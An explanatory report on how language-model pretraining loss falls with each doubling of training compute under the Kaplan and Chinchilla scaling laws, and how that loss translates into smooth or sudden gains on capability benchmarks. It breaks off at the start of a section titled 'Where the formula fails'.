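# From pretraining loss to capability: what each doubling of training compute buys

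## Pretraining loss, compute doublings and measures of capability

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers track that learning with the pretraining loss, the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen. The loss falls smoothly but very slowly as training uses more compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a formula in which the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Under this formula, each doubling of compute reduces the loss by about 3.4% (2^−0.050 ≈ 0.966), and halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or roughly a million times the compute.

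Over the same years, the models' capabilities improved in larger and less regular steps than their loss. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 operations, a factor of about 70 at each step, with a visible leap in quality each time. Each step is a little over six doublings, which reduces the loss by about a fifth on the exponent above. Leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts. They could do neither reliably when ChatGPT launched, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Forecasting what models will be able to do after the next doubling of compute therefore requires translating a predicted loss into a prediction of capability.

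### What the loss measures

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their 96 gigabytes of web text contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about 0.7 of a word, or a little over four bytes (an unaccented English letter takes one byte).

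At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The scoring rule ignores all of these except *p*, the probability of the token that did come next, and charges the model −log *p*. A model that was certain and right pays nothing. The average charge is the cross-entropy, and on held-out text this is the pretraining loss:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

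where *n* is the number of tokens. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is 0.693 nats.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. Its losses on those tokens are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the cross-entropy, which is the average loss per token, is 2 bits, or 1.39 nats. Perplexity is 2 raised to the cross-entropy in bits. Here it is 4, which means the model did as well as an even guess among four tokens. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

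Whether a drop in loss seems negligible also depends partly on the units. If a doubling of compute lowers a model's loss by 3.4%, from 3 to 2.9 nats per token, its perplexity falls by about a tenth, from about 20 to about 18. No amount of compute brings the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Researchers call the part that no model could remove the irreducible loss, and the rest, which falls with scale, the reducible loss.

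A loss per token has one awkward property: it depends on the tokenizer. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, each of them harder, so two models can differ in loss per token merely because their tokenizers cut the text differently. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total charge by the length of the text in bytes. In the formula that *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives,

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats ÷ 0.693)

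At 4.2 bytes per token, a loss of 3 nats per token is about 1.03 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to testing practice, recommends this measure because it does not depend on the tokenizer.

Bits per byte is not fully neutral between tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed it for untrained models that gave every token the same probability. A neutral measure would give all of these models the same score. On English web text, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries, and two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte. That difference is nearly as large as the entire loss in the example above, though it may not stay that large after training.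 Comparisons of loss are safest between models that share a tokenizer and a test text.

### Compute, doublings and effective compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan and colleagues give a simple way to estimate the total. When a network with *N* parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) processes one token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2*N* operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again, 4*N*. With *D* tokens of training text,

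C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Doubling that to 2.4 × 10^20 allows a model twice the size, twice the text, or a smaller increase in both. The compute-optimal split is the one that reaches the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, which is a doubling every six months, according to Forethought, citing the research organisation Epoch AI. More recent figures on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page cover hardware rather than single training runs. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, and the record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

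The number of operations alone is a poor basis for comparing training runs from different years, because researchers also find ways to reach the same loss with fewer operations. Forecasters therefore multiply physical compute by an efficiency factor and call the product effective compute. In an illustration used by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one FLOP with 2025 software may do as much as ten with 2020 software.

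Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress from over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula for the loss in which each year of progress acts as if the model and the dataset had grown. From this they estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, better methods multiply effective compute by between 1.8 and more than 5 a year. In Forethought's round numbers, physical compute grows by a factor of 4 a year and algorithms contribute a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 12. That is about three and a half doublings a year, two of them from physical compute.

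A single efficiency factor may be a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that measured gains depend strongly on how much compute a model uses and which older model serves as the baseline, and that much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may be a by-product of growing compute budgets. If a method saves a larger factor at larger scale, each FLOP yields more effective compute in a large run than in a small one. It should therefore be clear whether a claim about "each doubling" refers to raw FLOP or effective compute.

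### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces the base model that the loss describes.

The public rarely uses a model straight from pretraining, because developers usually post-train it first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples from a chosen domain, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may come from human judgements, or from an automatic check where answers can be verified, as in mathematics and code. Developers then often add scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools and carry out plans. They may also let the model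 generate a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute when the model is used.

The same review reports that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs. This shift matters for any forecast based on pretraining loss. The efficiency factor of Ho and colleagues, who deliberately left out post-training improvements, includes neither of the two growing sources.

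### Measures of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, which can be scored without having the model write anything. In the standard procedure, as Schaeffer and Koyejo describe it, the testing software appends each option to the question in turn, computes the probability that the model gives to that option, and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. The options may be appended as the letters A to D or as the full text of each answer.

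Exact-match accuracy is stricter because the model has to produce an answer that equals the reference. For programming problems, testers more often use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Increasing *k* can only raise this share, so pass@1 and pass@100 scores are not comparable.

METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do unaided, measures a model's time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, fit a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. A capability index instead infers one number per model from its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to do this that estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, without assuming any relation between capability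 and compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks so that it can track trends over longer periods.

| Measure | Unit | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | share of questions | the guessing rate (25% with four options) | 100% |
| Exact-match accuracy | share of questions | 0% | 100% |
| pass@k | share of problems | 0% | 100% |
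| Time horizon | human working time | zero | none in principle |
| Capability index | points on an arbitrary scale | none | none in principle |

The qualifier "in principle" matters in that table because any actual set of tasks has a longest task, and any actual collection of benchmarks has a hardest benchmark.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer whose compute grows slowly eventually catches up with one whose compute grows fast, whereas on many measures without a limit the gap persists. The paper also shows that one kind of measure can easily be converted into the other. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% adds one point to accuracy, and cutting it from 40% to 20% adds twenty, but both halve the number of mistakes, so they count as equal progress on a logarithmic scale of error, which has no upper limit.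 Which scale is right depends on what the user needs from the model.

### From compute to useful work, and the appeal of one rate

Getting from a bigger training run to a useful model involves three steps, each of which needs its own evidence. More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss raises scores on tasks, and higher scores are associated with more useful work.

The step from compute to loss has the most regular evidence of the three. Kaplan and colleagues found trends that held over more than six orders of magnitude. The step from loss to task score is looser, because the loss averages over every token and a task depends on only a few of them. Schaeffer and Koyejo make this precise for multiple choice by splitting the loss on a correct answer, in bits, into the parts that come from responding with one of the listed options at all, picking the right option, and spelling it out. Accuracy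 depends only on picking the right option, so a model can become much better at predicting the text of correct answers without answering any more questions correctly. Post-training also affects this step, since the model tested is usually no longer the base model whose loss the developer measured.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often score well in controlled tests but do worse at work in real conditions. It attributes the gap partly to some benchmark questions having leaked into training data and partly to tests covering a narrow set of tasks.

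Forecasters would like to collapse all this into one number, the gain per doubling, and the reason is easy to see from the algebra. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the time horizon as some function of effective compute and derive

growth rate of horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency)

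Here γ is the return to compute, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. If γ is constant, every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 2^γ, so a forecast of compute budgets can be converted into a forecast of capability. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the horizon, and OpenAI's own spending projections delay a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, though these dates would shift if γ changed.

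Longer-range forecasts have the same structure. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report expressed the requirement for human-level AI as an amount of effective compute, using the human brain as the anchor. The AI Futures Project still expresses the requirement in effective compute but estimates the amount by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Open Philanthropy's framework treats the time between AI that could do 20% of tasks and AI that could do all of them as a distance in capability divided by an average speed.

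Accuracy cannot keep rising by a fixed amount per doubling of compute, because it cannot exceed 100%. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. That is 3.6 points per doubling, a rate that would take accuracy from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100% in about 21 doublings. The rate also differs between tests. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with far more scatter around the trend.

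## How much the loss falls with each doubling of compute

Two formulas have shaped how researchers answer this question, and at first they seem to disagree. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), each doubling of compute lowers the total loss by about 3.4%. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) give a formula in which each doubling removes about 10% of the reducible loss. For the largest model they trained, that is only about 1% of the total loss.

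### The two laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted power laws to the total loss. Where data was plentiful, doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no flattening in the range they tested, so their formula has no term for an irreducible loss. The formula also implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and the training text only 1.8 times as long. Developers mostly took a similar approach. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, each trained on 300 billion tokens.

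Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

with *N* and *D* as before and *E* as the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss that comes from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss that comes from a limited amount of training. Their fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

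They then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, using roughly as much compute as Gopher. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a fall of 2.8%. On web text from the Pile, a public text collection, the measured loss fell from 0.691 to 0.667 bits per byte, or 3.5%, though Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). By the formula, correcting the split of compute between parameters and tokens lowered the loss about as much as two doublings of compute would have.

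### Deriving the compute exponent

The formula has one exponent for parameters and another for data, so to calculate the gain per doubling of compute, we must assume that the developer always splits the budget optimally between the two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the algebra for this split.

Since C ≈ 6ND, the data follows from the model size: D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a loss that depends on *N* alone for a given budget:

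L = E + A × N^−a + B × (C/6)^−b × N^b

A larger model shrinks the second term and raises the third, because it leaves less compute for text. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to *N* is zero. Multiplying that condition by *N* gives

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

In words, at the best split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Solving for *N* and *D* gives

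N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

With these growth rates, both A/N^a and B/D^b shrink in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). The reducible loss is their sum, so it shrinks at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−s), where s = ab/(a+b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, s = 0.0952/0.62 ≈ 0.154. Each doubling of compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 10%, since 2^−0.154 ≈ 0.90.

Halving the reducible loss means halving both of its terms. That takes 2^(1/0.34) ≈ 7.7 times the parameters and 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9 times the data, or about 91 times the compute. Fogelson and colleagues also put the compute multiple at roughly 90. This is about six and a half doublings, compared with the twenty needed to halve the total loss under the 2020 law.

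The same algebra gives the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which scales as C^((a−b)/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the ratio stays constant. With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, it rises by about 7% per doubling of compute.

### Why 10% of the reducible loss is 1% of the total

At Chinchilla's size, the formula gives 0.083 nats of loss from the model's limited size and 0.163 from the limited data. Together these make up the reducible loss, which is about 0.25 nats out of a total of 1.94, or 13%. Doubling compute, with the increase split evenly between model size and data, lowers the loss by about 0.024 nats, which is 10% of the reducible loss and 1.3% of the total loss.

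The general rule is that the percentage fall in total loss equals the percentage fall in reducible loss times the reducible share. That share shrinks as models improve, so a constant 10% turns into an ever smaller fraction of the total. It also goes some way to reconciling the two laws. When the reducible part is a third of the loss, the Chinchilla formula gives a fall of about 3.3% per doubling, almost the 2020 figure. It puts that point at a loss of 2.5 nats and a budget of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A model with 260 million parameters uses that much over the 131 billion tokens of the standard run in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. A straight power law can fit well over a limited range there and still promise too much at a thousand times the compute. (The two teams used different text and tokenizers, so the match is only approximate.)

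### The uncertain floor

Researchers can't measure the irreducible loss directly, so they infer it from how the loss curve bends. A higher irreducible loss with a steeper approach to it can fit much the same data as a lower one with a more gradual approach.

The published Chinchilla constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original figures and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. One of the original lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

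A good reason to prefer the re-fit is that it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and that its two other methods supported. The original constants imply about 70. The re-fit gives a compute exponent of 0.178, so each doubling of compute removes 11.6% of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, compared with 91 times under the original constants.

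The re-fit's higher floor, however, leaves less loss to remove. At Chinchilla's size the reducible loss is 0.157 nats under the re-fit, so a doubling removes 0.018 nats, or 0.9% of the total loss, compared with 1.3% under the original constants. The difference matters more at larger scales. After ten more doublings, split evenly between model and data, the original constants give a loss of 1.78 and the re-fit gives 1.86. The next doubling then lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats under the original constants and 0.005 under the re-fit.

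Even the re-fit has a standard error of 0.03 on *E*, about a fifth of the reducible loss left at Chinchilla's size. Estimates from small experiments are less certain. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of *E* varied widely. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits DeepMind's own data well as a whole. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

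Later fits on other text give similar compute exponents. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) uses DeepMind's results on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and forces the two exponents to be equal. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) covers a recent architecture and corpus, with OLMo3-style models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on the open corpus Dolma-3. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the fitted exponents.

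| Fit | E (nats) | a (parameters) | b (data) | s (compute) | Reducible loss removed per doubling | Compute to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.154 | 10% | 91 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 12% | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 12% | 51 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 1.35 | 0.283 | 0.435 | 0.171 | 11% | 57 times |

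The floors can't be compared across rows because they depend on the text and the tokenizer. The compute exponent varies much less than the two exponents it is calculated from. I would not rely on its second decimal place, though, because the 95% intervals that Qin and colleagues report for *a* and *b* allow a compute exponent from about 0.14 to 0.21, which means each doubling cuts the loss above the floor by 9% to 13%. Their typical error on a single run is about 4% of the total loss, several times the reduction from one doubling at Chinchilla's size.

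### Why the two laws disagreed about model size

The papers give conflicting advice on how to spend compute, and the difference in floors does not explain the conflict. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated roughly C^0.5. The DeepMind team tested both recommendations at 10^21 FLOP by training a model with 4.74 billion parameters, following Kaplan, and one with 2.80 billion, following their own estimate. The smaller model reached the lower loss.

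Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from the 2020 results to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule length for every run and measured the loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Many of the 2020 models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the best loss curves slightly, so a trend fitted to small models differs from one fitted to large models.

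In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues obtained a law close to the 2020 one by copying its batch size and learning-rate schedule and leaving the output layer out of the parameter count. That schedule has a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters needs only 1 billion tokens, so its whole run would fit inside the warm-up. As a result, small budgets appear to favour even smaller models trained for longer, and the best model size appears to grow faster with the budget than it really does. Lourie and colleagues report that Pearce and Song also traced discrepancies between the major studies to small-scale experiments.

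### Tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that the main cause is that small models need far more tuning than researchers usually give them. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate and batch size). They fitted the law to models with up to 34 million parameters and tested it on the larger ones.

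No scaling law was visible with 4 configurations per size, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64 configurations but extrapolated weakly, and it was accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters mattered much less, since each of the six methods tested produced a reasonable law.

Loss was less sensitive to configuration in larger models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Thorough tuning matters most for small models, where it takes little compute, since a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

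Uneven tuning can bias the estimated gain per doubling as well as add noise to it. Suppose a series of models spans a hundredfold range of compute and the true exponent is 0.154. If poor tuning raises the smallest model's reducible loss by 10% and doesn't affect the largest model's, a line through the two gives an exponent of 0.174. Each doubling then seems to remove 11.4% of the reducible loss rather than 10%. That error is nearly as large as the difference between the original Chinchilla fit and its correction.

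### Training past the optimal point

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

A developer who holds the parameter count *N* fixed can use extra compute only to train on more data, which shrinks only the data term of the loss. Using the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the first doubling past Chinchilla's position lowers the loss by 0.017 nats if it all goes into data, and by 0.018 if it is split equally between parameters and data. After four doublings, the 70-billion-parameter model has seen 22 trillion tokens and reached a loss of 1.926. With the equal split, the model has 280 billion parameters, four times as many, and its loss is 0.013 nats lower, at 1.913. The fifth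 doubling lowers the smaller model's loss by only 0.006 nats, compared with 0.011 with the equal split, and no amount of text can take the smaller model's loss below 1.90.

All of this assumes fresh text. Qin and colleagues measured how much repeated text helps and found that the benefit levels off. On their fitted constants, a 600-million-parameter model with a corpus of 20 tokens per parameter can gain at most as much from repetition as from four more corpora of the same size, no matter how often the text is repeated. For a 7-billion-parameter model, which is well beyond the sizes they tested, the same constants give a limit of about one and a half corpora. Doubling compute by repeating text can therefore lower the loss much less than the table suggests.

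### Better algorithms: a shifted curve or a steeper one

Some new training methods make every run behave as though it had *k* times the compute. This multiplies the reducible loss by k^−s, and each doubling of compute still removes the same percentage of it. Ho and colleagues estimated an efficiency factor of this kind. A threefold gain in efficiency, roughly a year of algorithmic progress, removes about 16% of the reducible loss on the original Chinchilla exponent. Other methods raise the exponent, so their benefit grows with the size of the run.

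*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* analyzes a case of the second kind, the move from the 2020 split to the Chinchilla split. Under the 2020 advice, training data grows only as C^0.27, so the data term shrinks as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^−0.076. That term dominates in very large runs, so each doubling of compute removes about 5% of the reducible loss instead of 10%. The paper finds that from about 10^23 FLOP, the compute saved by switching is roughly a power law in the budget. A gain like this can happen only once, because no split beats the optimal one.

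It is harder to tell whether newer architectures and data have made the curve steeper. Qin and colleagues' recent models give an exponent of 0.171, which lies between the original Chinchilla estimate and its re-fit, both based on runs from 2022 or earlier. We would expect this if four years of progress had mostly shifted the curve rather than steepened it, but their interval is too wide to rule out a real change in either direction.

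## Why one loss curve gives smooth or sudden gains on different scores

Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the reducible loss, and some test scores rise just as steadily. On other tests, every small model in a series scored no better than guessing, while the largest did far better. Researchers disagree about how much of such a jump comes from the model and how much from the scoring method.

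### Abilities that appeared with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected the early cases of sudden gains. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. As compute increases, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise well above it.

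Many of their cases involve few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model completes a new one without further training. Others involve a technique that helps only models above a certain size, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer.

| Ability | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
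|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion |
| Gains from chain-of-thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion |
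| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion |

The scales in the table span almost 15 doublings, and Wei and colleagues warn that an ability won't necessarily always appear at the same scale. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200, Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the larger GPT-3 and Google's larger LaMDA did not, even though PaLM had used less compute. Better data may be the reason. Two of the researchers also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task improved suddenly. The share that did was relatively low for arithmetic, the source of some of the earliest examples.

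The models in these charts are also far apart in training compute. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of 13.6, or 3.8 doublings, and the two largest Gopher models by a factor of 43, or 5.4 doublings. Even a score that rose steadily across such a gap would look like a jump on the chart.

Wei and colleagues considered scoring as a possible cause of the sudden gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP scored close to chance, but their cross-entropy on the correct answers was already improving, so they were getting better in a way the scores did not show. Wei and colleagues still considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because results on three tasks with written answers jumped even under scores that give partial credit. On the written tasks whose cross-entropy they plotted, the cross-entropy curve also bent at the scale where the scores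 rose.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) puts much more weight on the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if all five digits are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores about 3%. At 70% per digit it scores 17%, and at 90% it scores 59%. Accuracy per digit rises by 20 points each time, but the score rises by about 14 points and then by about 42.

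"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of score creates the jump, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On longer answers, exact-match accuracy rose suddenly as model size increased. The same outputs improved smoothly with size when scored by token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

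The size of the test matters too. A test with 100 questions can't distinguish a model that solves one in a thousand from a model that solves none. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even on exact match. However, they had only four model sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Four points with a gap that large could fit either a smooth curve or a fairly abrupt one.

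"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published BIG-Bench results for models that weren't open to queries. At most 5 of 39 scoring rules produced a jump. In Wei's hand-annotated list of jumps, more than 92% appeared under exact-match accuracy or multiple-choice accuracy. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules, because if it scored nearly all its tasks with them, nearly all jumps would appear there regardless. The paper responds that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several rules, and the other rules seldom produced jumps.

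They also used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA on multiple-choice tasks where its score had jumped. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so it changes gradually as the probabilities change. The jumps disappeared again.

Schaeffer and colleagues then produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any:

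- They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.
- With transformers (the type of network behind language models) that classified handwritten characters, they gave credit only if every image in a sequence was right. Accuracy on single images rose gradually, but the new score jumped.
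- The same trick worked on a standard network for recognising handwritten digits, with credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

These experiments show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but they can't establish that every jump in language models arose this way. The authors say only that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages and that others may be real.

Researchers still disagree about why jumps remained under some partial-credit scores in Wei and colleagues' 2022 analysis. Those scores included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words of an answer with those of a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated both and found that they also change sharply, since a small change in the error rate per token can move them a lot. That weakens the 2022 argument but doesn't explain the bend in the cross-entropy. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026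 review of research on model internals, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports thresholds that remained under the Brier score.

It is also unclear how much a smooth score helps anyone who needs the task done. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people often care about the score that jumps, because a model's usefulness depends on it, and that researchers may find the smooth alternative only after seeing the jump. A program with one wrong token may not run, so a low edit distance from the correct program is little help to someone who needs to use it. A smooth score is valuable for forecasting only if it can be converted back into the score people care about.

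### From loss per token to accuracy

The conversion is simple in an idealised case. Since the loss on a token is −ln *p*, the model gives the correct token a probability of e^−L. If an answer has *T* tokens and the model must get all of them right, then

accuracy ≈ (e^−L)^T = exp(−L × T)

Fogelson and colleagues, extending the 2023 argument, take *L* to be the reducible loss and let it fall as a power of compute, L = A × C^−s. Substituting gives

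accuracy ≈ exp(−A × T × C^−s)

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that is steepest at 37% accuracy (1/e) instead of 50%.

Suppose *L* starts at 0.5 nats per token and falls by 10% with each doubling of training compute, roughly the Chinchilla rate. The table compares a one-token answer with a 20-token answer.

| Doublings | L (nats) | 1-token accuracy | Points added by the next doubling | 20-token accuracy | Points added by the next doubling |
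|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 61% | 3.1 | 0.005% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 84% | 1.5 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 94% | 0.6 | 30% | 3.8 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.2 | 65% | 2.8 |

Both accuracy columns come from the same loss. The gain per doubling shrinks steadily for the short answer, but for the long one it starts near zero, peaks around the twentieth doubling and then declines. Accuracy on the 20-token task rises by an average of 0.3 points per doubling over the first ten doublings and 2.7 points per doubling over the next ten.

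Early accuracy gains on the long answer are too small to see on an ordinary chart. The first doubling multiplies accuracy by 2.7, but only from one success in about 22,000 attempts to one in about 8,100. Edit distance would show the early progress, because the expected number of wrong tokens out of 20 falls from 7.9 at the start to 3.2 after ten doublings, 1.2 after twenty and 0.4 after thirty.

At the top of the curve, the error rate is approximately *L* × *T*, so halving it takes the same six or seven doublings of training compute as halving the loss.

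A longer answer delays the rise without making it steeper. Because *L* and *T* enter the formula only as a product, making an answer 20 times as long has the same effect as making the loss 20 times as high, which takes about 28 doublings of compute to offset. The 20-token curve is therefore the 1-token curve shifted that far to the right. On either curve, no single doubling adds more than 3.9 points, and climbing from 10% to 90% takes about 29 doublings.

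The formula accounts well for a long flat stretch near zero, but it can only explain jumps of limited size. If loss falls by 10% per doubling, four doublings (slightly more than the gap between GPT-3's two largest versions) can add at most 15 points. A bigger jump on an exact-match task requires the loss on that task's answers to fall faster than the loss on ordinary text. If it fell by 30% per doubling, four doublings could add as much as 48 points.

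The loss on one task can fall at its own rate because the pretraining loss averages over all kinds of text. A faster fall on one task would produce a bend like the one Wei and colleagues saw in the cross-entropy. In that case, the scoring rule amplifies the jump, but some of the change comes from the model.

### Where the formula fails

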